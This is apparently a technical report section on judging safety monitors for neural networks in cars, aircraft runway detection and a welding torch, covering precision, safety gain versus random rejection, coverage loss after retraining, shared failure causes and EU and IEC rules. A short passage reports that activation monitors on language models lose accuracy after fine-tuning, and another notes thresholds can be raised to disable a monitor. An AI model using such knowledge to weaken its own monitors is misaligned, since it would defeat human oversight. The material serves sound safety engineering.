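Researchers often fill their test sets with bad cases because rare failures take too long to collect. Precision on such a set, like the one LNE used to test the Renault monitor, is a poor guide to the share of alarms that will be genuine in a factory. One test set in *Drive the Thoughts* had a smaller share of bad cases, with nine unsafe driving plans and 91 safe ones, and the monitors raised between 18 and 44 false alarms on it. Even a monitor that caught all nine unsafe plans with only 18 false alarms would have a precision of 33%.

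A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing can still raise mostly false alarms in use. The temporal-logic monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* raised none in 100 normal scenarios, but by the paper's calculation its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 1% of scenarios contained a silent failure and the monitor caught 94% of them, as it did in the test, only 21% of its alarms would be genuine.

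Recall depends on the mix of bad cases in the test, though not on their number. If 95% of the bad images are completely black and the rest have faint reflections, a monitor can reach 95% recall without catching any of the reflections. Accuracy is even less useful, because when 1% of images are bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

AUROC has a different problem, because it covers every threshold, including those that would stop the line every few seconds. *EvoEye* (2026) compares driving monitors in a better way, by setting each monitor's threshold to flag 1% or 5% of the frames in safe scenarios, then counting the collisions that the monitor warned of in advance. The torch would need a much stricter limit on false alarms.

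### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the machine loses. In the simplest version, which Dario and colleagues use, every test image counts equally. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the network gets image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it accepts. For $n$ images,

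$$SG=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i a_i,\qquad RH=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(1-a_i),\qquad AC=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-w_i)\,a_i.$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate, which the monitor cannot change. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by this error rate, and its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of the network's answers that are correct.

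The three measures are useful because they put the monitor's benefits and drawbacks on one scale. With 1% bad images, the check from the first example has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.0495. It rejects more than five good images for every bad one it rejects, which is hard to see from its recall of 90%.

The general version of the measures scores what happens to the machine instead of counting images. Each outcome gets one score for safety and another for progress with the task. The team then compares how the machine scores with its monitor, without it, and with a perfect network. Safety gain can be negative in this version because a false alarm may cause harm.

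The choice of version can change the result completely. *Unifying Evaluation* includes a test in which a simulated car drives along a street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The team ran it 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke and sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly:

| What the team scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
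|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When tested on single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with little loss of availability. In the simulated street, it prevented half of the accidents but cut the car's availability by 80%. Availability fell this much because the car stayed stopped after the first alarm, so one early false alarm made it unavailable for the rest of the run.

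The same paper tests a monitor for drones that have to make an emergency landing. The monitor examines each proposed landing zone more closely and rejects those that seem unsafe. It removed 80.5% of the hazard when scored zone by zone, but only about a third when scored by where the drone finally landed. If the monitor wrongly rejected a safe zone, the drone sometimes had no better option than to stop its motors and parachute down on the spot.

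A score for single images also ignores whether an alarm comes in time. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on a simulated car with a conventional controller, not a neural network. They compared alarms based on distance and closing speed with one based on how strongly the controller was acting to avoid the obstacles. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment when braking could prevent the crash. The 2,000 test scenarios included 309 crashes that braking could have prevented. Together, the alarms gave a warning in time for 231 of these, or 75%. An alarm also came in the other 78, typically 0.05 s too late, so recall would have been 100% if the deadline had been ignored.

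Chahine and colleagues then reran the 85 crashes that only the controller-based alarm had flagged in time, with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. This is much better evidence than a detection score because it shows the effect of acting on the alarm. However, braking at some other moment might have prevented many of the same crashes, and the team had not yet run that comparison.

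### The runway experiment and a comparison with chance

A monitor that rejects images at random also has a safety gain. If it rejects a share $s$ of all images without looking at them, it will on average catch the same share of the network's errors, so

$$SG_{\text{random}}=s\,(SG+RH),\qquad s=SG+AC.$$

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is a good place to apply this, because they published all three measures for every combination of their monitors. They trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The network failed on 20.2% of the images. (Its reported recall of 0.781 would imply at least 21.9%, but this small discrepancy hardly affects the comparison.)

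The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked the four image properties from DLR, and the OMS monitor was a box monitor. The last two columns below follow from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 |
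| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 0.056 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the network's errors, but they rejected 40.8% of the images to do it. Their safety gain was 0.097. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have achieved 0.082, so only 0.015 came from picking the right images. The network still failed on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor, so an aircraft that has to land using those images is only slightly better off.

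The OMS monitor did best, with nearly twice the safety gain of random rejection. The other two were barely better than random rejection. A random choice of the same number of images would catch as many errors as the OOD monitor about one time in four. When added to the other two, the OOD monitor rejected another 13.1% of the images. The network was wrong on 17.6% of these, the same as its error rate on all the images that the ODD and OMS monitors had accepted. On this test set, adding the OOD monitor was therefore no better than rejecting the same number of those accepted images at random.

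Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain, 0.097, is close to the sum of their separate gains, 0.127. But three monitors that rejected the same shares of images at random would produce a similar pattern, with separate gains totalling 0.101 and a combined gain of about 0.086. Nearly additive gains therefore show that the monitors reject different images, but not that they reject the images they should.

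An ODD monitor is still worth keeping because nobody has claimed that the network works outside its ODD, so using it there would be hard to defend even if it happened to be right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is too low for safety-critical use.

Like the runway monitors, a monitor that checks for unusual internal features in an image classifier does badly in this comparison. *Unifying Evaluation* tests it on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies with altered brightness. The classifier was wrong on 32.5% of the images, and the monitor rejected 22.8%. The monitor's safety gain was 0.074, the same as random rejection would give.

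### How a monitor can reach zero residual hazard

The OOD monitor was designed for abnormal images, but the ordinary test set contained few of them. Dario and colleagues therefore altered the 2,212 images in 15 ways, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The OOD monitor reached a residual hazard of zero on six of the 15 altered sets, but it did so by rejecting every image in five of them and 99.8% of the images in the sixth.

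Bensalem and colleagues describe this extreme case in theory: a monitor that lets no input through makes any network safe, but also useless. With light noise, the runway network was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of them. Where the OOD monitor did accept a fair number of images, it was often no better than chance at choosing them:

| Corruption | Monitor | Images rejected | Safety gain | Safety gain from random rejection | Residual hazard |
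|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightening | OOD | 100% | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Light noise | OOD | 99.8% | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.000 |
| Light fog | OOD | 40.0% | 0.089 | 0.097 | 0.153 |
| Medium frosted blur | OOD | 19.4% | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.327 |
| Strong noise | OMS | 13.2% | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.769 |

This comparison somewhat disadvantages the OOD monitor, because every image in a set has the same corruption. In service, the monitor would have to separate corrupted images from ordinary ones. If half of the images were ordinary and half were strongly brightened, its safety gain would be 0.323, compared with 0.240 for random rejection. The OOD monitor can detect conditions in which the network tends to fail, but it is poor at identifying the individual images that the network gets wrong.

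More worryingly, on images with strong noise, the OMS monitor rejected 46% of those the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong, which is much worse than chance. A likely reason is that this box monitor checks the internal values behind each detected runway. When noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there may be no detection to check, so the monitor accepts the image. The torch's network would not have this problem because it always outputs an offset, but a network that looks for cracks in welds would, and missing a crack is the most dangerous error it can make.

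A team should therefore publish the residual hazard together with the share of images its monitor rejects, and compare the monitor's safety gain with the gain from rejecting the same share at random. The comparison requires one multiplication and no new tests.

### When a better network makes the monitor worse

All of these measures apply to one version of the network. Terrosi and colleagues studied what happens when the network improves and the monitor stays the same. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training, labelled C1 to C5. The monitor was conventional software that tracked obstacles with a laser scanner, a sensor the network did not use. It braked the car when an obstacle was too close for the car's speed.

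Each version of the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest level, h0, had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Level h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles and h3 doubled both.

Repeating each drive with the monitor switched on would not have been a clean test. A false alarm could have slowed the car early on, and the hazard that caused the original crash might never have arisen. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

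1. They let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded its actions.
2. They replayed the same actions with the monitor running. Until 2 s before the recorded crash, they logged its alarms as false but did not let it brake.
3. In the last 2 s, an alarm triggered emergency braking. If the car avoided the crash, the monitor got credit for it.

Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented in this way. From C2 to C5, the results changed as follows:

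| Traffic level | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| h1 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| h2 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.1725 → 0.204 |
| h3 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

After the extra training, the network on its own crashed 26% less often at level h2, but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more often. The monitor still helped every version of the network, but it helped the better version much less.

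At these rates, C2 would cause 690 crashes over 1,000 km at level h2, of which the monitor would prevent about 518 and miss 172. C5 would cause 510, of which the monitor would prevent 306 and miss 204. The extra training therefore removed about 212 crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, which lowers coverage but does not change the monitored car's safety. The monitored car became more dangerous because C5 would also cause about 32 more crashes that the monitor would miss.

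The published results don't identify those extra crashes. They may happen because a more capable network drives faster and leaves the monitor less time to brake, but this is a guess.

An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

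### How far the driving result generalises

Terrosi and colleagues state that their result proves the effect can happen but is not evidence of how often it does. Without the monitor, even the best version of their very immature car crashed about once every 3.4 km in the lightest traffic. A mature product would fail far less often, and perhaps in different ways. The replay method also prevents the monitor from causing accidents, so the experiment leaves out harm from unnecessary braking.

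The comparison also depends on which versions one chooses. With the monitor, C2 was the safest version at every traffic level, but C5 was still safer than C1, so training did not make the car steadily less safe.

The 18% rise is also less certain than the fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60, which is much too large to be due to chance. Each version had 600 runs at level h2, with at most one crash per run. Even if every run had ended in a crash, a 95% confidence interval for the change would range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 45%. The rise appears at all four traffic levels, so chance is a less likely explanation, but all five versions came from a single course of training.

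Nobody appears to have published a direct replication as of December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of network and is mixed.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing, a common training technique, can make a network more accurate but its errors harder to catch. The technique teaches a classifier that a photograph is, for example, 90% likely to be a cat instead of certainly a cat. When they used the network's own confidence to reject doubtful answers, smoothing consistently made the rejections worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks trained with smoothing had to reject nearly everything to limit errors to 1% of the accepted answers.

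The paper traces the problem to how smoothing changes the scores. The more likely an answer is to be right, the more smoothing lowers the network's highest score, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Rescaling the scores after training largely repaired the damage. The effect of smoothing supports the point that accuracy and ease of monitoring can move in opposite directions, although the cause differs from the one in the driving simulation.

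Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, found the opposite trend. They trained four image classifiers, saved each one every ten passes through the training data, and tested three monitors that use the classifier's outputs. The monitors' ability to detect foreign images improved almost in proportion to the classifier's accuracy. However, the experiment did not measure how well the monitors detected the network's errors. The trend also had exceptions. With the most accurate version of one classifier, the three monitors had an AUROC of only 0.06 to 0.33 on images of pure noise, far worse than guessing.

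Monitors that read a model's internal values can also perform worse after the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors on the internal values of two language models, updated the models and tested the unchanged monitors again. After fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell by that much in only about 1% to 3% of cases.

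Duan's monitors got worse because training had moved the internal values they read. Realigning them to the updated model repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any new labels. Realignment would not have helped the driving monitor, because its laser scanner worked as well as before and only the network's crashes had changed. A box monitor on the torch could have both problems, so its coverage could still be lower after the team rebuilt the boxes.

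### Testing again after retraining

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a successful update is no evidence that safety survived it, and finds little direct evidence on automatic re-certification of systems that update continuously. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a team has to assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. For the torch, a sensible test would be:

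1. Run the old and new networks through the same scenarios without the monitor, and record every dangerous failure.
2. Run the failures again with the monitor, and count those that it averts in time.
3. Compare the number of dangerous failures per hour that get past the monitor. Coverage alone can fall even when the system has become safer.
4. If that number has risen, keep the old network until the team has improved the monitor or the new network.

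The team needs fresh scenarios as well as old failures, because the new network may handle all the old ones and fail somewhere else. Longer sequences need a simulator or a test rig rather than replayed camera images, because each offset moves the torch and changes the next image.

Because the torch's coverage target is so high, small changes in coverage matter. Suppose coverage was 99.9% before retraining, and retraining halves the rate of dangerous failures. The cell is then safer only if coverage stays above 99.8%. In 3,000 dangerous cases, the monitor would miss about three at 99.9% coverage and six at 99.8%, a difference too small to detect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 23,500 dangerous cases for each version of the network. Few teams could produce that many after every update, which is a good reason to retrain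 rarely.

The choice of training data also affects how much safety the monitor adds. Ferreira and colleagues recommend retraining the network on the inputs that the monitor flags. This improves the network, but it mainly removes failures that the monitor already catches, so coverage will tend to fall and the accident rate may hardly improve. Terrosi and colleagues suggest studying whether training on the monitor's alarms makes the loss of coverage worse. Until this is known, the torch's team should give priority to failures that the monitor missed. The team can find these by inspecting finished parts and by comparing the network's offsets with the laser's measurements.

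## Showing an assessor that the monitor can be trusted

An assessor decides whether a safety case is good enough for the machine to go into service. The coverage figure in the torch's safety case comes from tests in which the monitor was working. The assessor also has to know whether one cause could make the network and the monitor fail together, and how the team has checked the monitor's code and hardware.

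### How a network and its monitor fail together

Suppose a share $\beta$ of the network's dangerous failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, and the monitor averts a share $c_0$ of the rest. Its coverage is then

$$c=(1-\beta)\,c_0.$$

If $\beta$ is 1%, coverage can't exceed 99%, so the monitor misses at least ten times as many failures as the torch's 99.9% target allows. Even a perfect monitor would meet the target only if shared causes accounted for at most one dangerous failure in 1,000. Tests will not reveal this limit if no test case includes the shared cause.

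| What the two share | How they fail together | How to cut the link |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A dirty lens shifts the offset and also spoils the image that the monitor checks | Measure the seam with the laser |
| Training data | The images lack a certain reflection, so neither the network nor a learned monitor can handle it | Use physical rules, or train the monitor on separately collected failures |
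| Internal features | The network computes nothing that responds to the reflection, so a box monitor finds its values normal | Add a check that does not use the network's internal values |
| Processor | An overloaded processor delays both the offset and the alarm | Run the monitor and decision logic on a separate processor with its own power supply and clock |

Conventional safety circuits have the same problem. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a second channel tests the working channel and has its own means of bringing the machine to a safe state. The second channel should be as independent as possible, but part of the input side remains unprotected. For the torch, that part would be the camera.

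Duplicating the whole channel protects against random hardware faults, such as a broken wire, because the other copy still works, but not against systematic faults, such as a design mistake, because both copies contain the mistake. Running the torch's network on two processors would help if one processor broke, but not if the network misread a reflection. The usual remedy is diversity, which Klüver and colleagues describe as using different circuits, software designs and developers for the two channels.

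Even the laser is not completely independent of the camera. If both hang from one bracket and somebody knocks it, both measurements may shift by the same amount and still agree. The team can mount them separately and have each measure a fixed mark before every weld. Welding smoke could also block both sensors' view, so the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the laser reading is missing.

A team can test for links between the network's errors and the laser's that it has not thought of. Suppose the network and the laser are each wrong on 100 of the same 10,000 recorded images. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one image. If both are wrong in the same way on 20, a shared cause is almost certainly responsible, and the laser can catch at most 80% of the network's errors instead of about 99%.

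### Letting the monitor use a network's output

Every output check reads the network's output to judge it, but the conventional rule is that the monitor must not assume that output is correct. The monitor may therefore compare the network's offset with the laser's measurement, but it may not use the offset to aim the laser, because a wrong offset could make the laser measure the wrong edge.

According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards forbid the part of a system responsible for safety from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs. They cite ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software. Both standards were written for conventional software, so the ban presumably follows from their general requirements for independence and verification.

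Their May 2026 paper on Synergistic Simplex argues for relaxing the rule. In the earlier laser-scanner system, the safety side has no lane information, so it also brakes for harmless obstacles beside the car's lane. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety side can use the lanes that the neural network detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest.

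To work out when this is safe, Bansal and colleagues draw the system as a graph. Each arrow runs from one function to another that could inherit its faults. What the safety side may use depends on how a function is connected to the network's obstacle detector, which is the function under supervision:

- **Independent functions** have no chain of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. The safety side may use them, and lane detection is the example.
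- **Upstream functions** feed the obstacle detector. The safety side may not use them, because one fault could then disable both the detector and the check on it.
- **Downstream functions** depend on the obstacle detector. The paper excludes them because using them would create a loop, which its proof can't handle.

The main theorem is that if the lanes are right and only the obstacle detector fails, the safety side still stops the fault from causing harm. The proof is short because the original guarantee never covered wrong lanes. A car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, so Bansal and colleagues assume the lanes are correct, just as they assume the brakes work.

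The change does have a cost when both detectors fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault makes the final command unsafe, $f_2$ the same probability for an unchecked obstacle fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety side. With both detectors wrong, the probability of an unsafe command is:

| Design | Probability | If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
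| Network alone | $f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$ | 0.75 |
| Earlier system | $f_1$ | 0.50 |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3$ | 0.625 |

The team tested each design in ten simulated runs per scene, with an obstacle that the network missed. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time with the network alone and always stopped with either safety design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no collisions, but the car finished the route in only one run of ten with the earlier system, compared with seven with Synergistic Simplex. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. However, the scenes had clear weather and no traffic, so the gain on real roads could be very different.

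The safety side can also send information back to the network's planner. In a separate simulator, it sent the location of the missed obstacle, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes instead of just stopping. The team has not yet run the links in both directions together in one system.

The weakest part of the argument is its definition of independence, which requires only that neither function uses the other's output. The lane and obstacle detectors can still share a camera, and in the tests they were parts of one network. If each is wrong in one situation in 1,000, and a tenth of those errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong at once in about one situation in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as if their errors were independent.

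The proof avoids this case by assuming that the lanes are correct and no sensor fails. It also assumes that obstacles are not moving towards the car and information flows in one direction within a single cycle. A system that feeds earlier outputs back into its detectors would need a new proof.

An assessor could reasonably accept this kind of design if the borrowed information comes from a separate sensor and the safety analysis already treats an error in it as dangerous. For example, a second network with its own camera might identify the part in the fixture for the torch's monitor. A misidentified part would already count as dangerous because it would send the torch to the wrong place. But a barcode could identify the part without a network, which would make the design much easier to justify.

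### Verifying the monitor's own code

Simple rules are the easiest to verify, but even they can hide errors. Computers represent an undefined result as "not a number", and any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another is false. A rule that raises an alarm when the offset is below −1.0 or above 1.0 mm would therefore accept it, while a rule that accepts only offsets between −1.0 and 1.0 mm would reject it. The team should test each rule with missing, frozen and late readings, as well as with values just inside and outside the limits.

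Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, replaces such tests with proofs that cover every input. LeanSafeHRC, published in November 2026, is a monitor for robots that work beside people. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer also checks proofs, so the proofs apply to the same definitions that run as the monitor. At each step, the monitor:

1. compares the distance between the person and the robot with two limits, and rates the risk as safe, warning or danger;
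2. raises the rating to at least "warning" if the robot is too fast, to at least "danger" if it presses too hard, and to "emergency" if there is an emergency signal;
3. selects the mildest permitted action, which is to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

Rashid proves that the monitor always selects the mildest action permitted for the current rating, and that the robot continues at normal speed only when the rating is safe. The monitor gave the expected answers in seven example scenarios, but it has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data.

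These theorems hold for any limits, including unsafe ones. If somebody set both distance limits to zero, the monitor would satisfy all three theorems and still let the robot run into a person. The proofs also leave out the sensors and the monitor's response time. Because LeanSafeHRC checks each state by itself, adding a vote or a CUSUM would require further proofs about sequences of readings.

An engineer could check that table by hand because it has only 16 combinations of risk rating and action. Proofs are more useful where several numerical limits interact, as in the second step. For the torch, the rules for returning control to the network would be a good candidate for proof.

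### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection tests what happens when a component fails. Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, which gave every design exactly the same missed detection. The torch's team should inject faults into the network's output and also into the monitor:

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
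| Add 0.6 mm to the network's offset | Alarm within 1.0 s |
| Repeat the last camera image indefinitely | Alarm, although the image looks normal |
| Disconnect the laser | Stop |
| Shut down the monitor program | Stop |
| Delay every verdict by 0.2 s | Stop, because the verdicts are late |

These tests show whether the alarm reaches the torch in time. They can't supply the coverage figure, because a constant error of 0.6 mm may be unusually easy to detect.

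A monitor can also fail silently between tests. Suppose this happens once every 10,000 hours on average. If the team tests the monitor once per 8-hour shift, a fault lasts 4 hours on average before somebody finds it, so the monitor is out of action 0.04% of the time. The torch's monitor may miss only 0.1% of failures, and this downtime uses up 40% of that allowance. With a weekly test, the downtime would be 0.84%, more than eight times the allowance. A sensible test would feed in a known wrong offset before each shift and confirm that the torch stops.

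The team must also show that the monitor does not disturb the network. It can run the network on the same recorded images with the monitor off, running normally and overloaded. The network's offsets should be identical in all three cases, and its slowest cycle should stay below 0.1 s. This test matters most for monitors that read internal values, because their probes add work inside the network's program. The monitor should not have permission to write to the network's memory.

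Functional-safety standards cover accidental faults. Klüver and colleagues point to separate cybersecurity standards, such as the IEC 62443 series, for deliberate attacks. An attacker, or an operator tired of false alarms, could disable a monitor just by raising its thresholds, so the system should record every threshold change.

### Updating failure rates from operation

Evidence from before commissioning gets weaker as conditions change. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (August 2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for updating a component's estimated failure rate with data from operation. The component can run in shadow mode, in which its outputs have no effect on the machine, or under a protective monitor. The main idea is to keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn.

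After $r$ successes and $s$ failures in one situation, the standard settings give

$$\text{estimated success rate}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. If the system assigns an 80% probability to fog, it adds 0.8 of an observation to the foggy count and 0.2 to the clear count. In a simulation of eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates moved close to the true rates over 5,000 cycles.

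Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a network that finds people in driving photographs:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Performance in fog is very poor, which is not visible in the overall figure. The separate estimates also let a team adjust for a new site. If 70% of the people there appeared in clear daylight and 30% in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall would be 0.53, not 0.65.

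Herd and colleagues treat the result for fog mainly as a lack of data. But if the 22 cases are independent, the true recall is between about 0.10 and 0.44 with 95% probability, well below the overall figure. Several of the people may appear in the same photograph, so the real range could be wider. There is enough evidence to keep the network from being used in fog at dawn, even though its exact recall in those conditions is still unknown.

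Wrong labels can create false confidence, although Herd and colleagues conclude that they mostly just blur the differences between situations. Mislabelling only 1% of the clear-daytime cases as fog at dawn would raise their formula's estimate of recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.50 and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, making the estimate less accurate but seemingly more certain.

The method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and gives old data the same weight as new. The counts therefore have to restart after retraining, and an estimate may stay too optimistic for a long time if performance gradually worsens. The method has no entry for a situation that nobody listed. Adding factors multiplies the number of situations, and many of them will have hardly any data.

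For the torch, operating data can establish the network's failure rate much sooner than the monitor's coverage. Suppose ten cells run day and night for a year, and each network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. The team would record about 88 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. Even if the monitor averted all 88, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that coverage is above 96.7%. The team would still need deliberately produced failures to support the 99.9% figure.

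### Binding law in the European Union

New machines will have to meet the European Union's amended Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from 20 January 2027. The original 2023 text gave 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists the corrected date. Klüver and colleagues note that the regulation explicitly treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. A supplier who sold the torch's monitor separately would therefore probably be selling a safety component, even if the monitor contained no machine learning.

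The EU's AI Act would also have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to AI in machines, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that in July 2026. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

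The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure would endanger them. A learned monitor for the torch fits the first part, and the torch's network may fit the second. Either would count as high-risk only if the law also required a third party to assess the product.

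Renault's weld inspection is harder to classify. The new definition leaves out AI used only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control, but a missed crack in a rear-axle weld could injure somebody. However, the inspection system is part of the factory, not the car. A manufacturer in this position should get a legal opinion before designing the monitor.

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The law presumes that a high-risk system meeting those standards also meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for AI (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the rule). This is of little help so far, because only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

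Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise the delay and argue that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record to explain why. Investigators would have the same difficulty explaining a failure of a torch monitor that kept no log, so the team should keep a log even if the law doesn't require one yet.

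Aviation has its own safety law. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have to wait for those rules.

### Voluntary standards and drafts

IEC 61508 is a voluntary standard, but customers and assessors often expect manufacturers to follow it. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), partly by how often they may fail dangerously. To reach a level, a team also has to take measures against systematic faults, so a low measured failure rate is not enough. Two related standards cover machines. IEC 62061 uses only SILs 1 to 3, and ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a to e.

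Klüver and colleagues say that the traditional requirements do not permit AI-based algorithms in safety circuits. This rules out a learned monitor, but not one that compares the torch's position with a laser reading.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. As a technical report, it offers information but sets no requirements. Its successor is a series of technical specifications called TS 22440. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the scope of the second part again includes using conventional technology to keep a system with AI safe. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it in April 2026.

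In aviation, the most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The second issue of its concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval, and the agency may refer to it in individual projects.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. The page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, gives 30 June 2027 as the target for a document with supporting information.

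### Whether a monitor lowers the demands on the network

IEC 61508 lets a monitor reduce the demands on the system it monitors, under strict conditions. A manufacturer may treat an ordinary control system as outside the safety system if separate, independent safety functions protect against its failures. The manufacturer may not then claim that the control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours. The torch's network fails more often than that, once in 1,000 hours, so it could stay outside the safety system. However, the monitor would then have to provide all of the required risk reduction and meet the standard itself.

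This works for the laser check but would be hard to justify for a box monitor, which is not separate from the network. Any learned monitor would have to meet the requirements that the team avoided for the network.

Established practice for aircraft systems also allows a function to have a lower level of development assurance when an independent function protects against its failure. It is not yet clear how far this will apply to neural networks. EASA's concept paper has about 38 pages on learning assurance, its term for evidence about how a team trained and tested a network, and about two on risk mitigation. It treats a monitor with a conventional backup as an extra layer of protection against the risk that remains, so an applicant should not expect a monitor to replace learning assurance.

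The AI Act's definition of a safety component does not mention monitors. A monitor with 99.9% coverage still misses one dangerous failure in 1,000, so a manufacturer might argue only weakly that a network can't endanger anybody because a monitor catches its failures.

### What an assessor should ask to see

1. A list of everything that the network and the monitor share, with a test result for each shared cause of failure.
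2. The number of dangerous cases behind the coverage figure, how the team produced them, and how many alarms were missing or late.
3. The share of good inputs that the monitor rejects, at the same threshold as the coverage figure.
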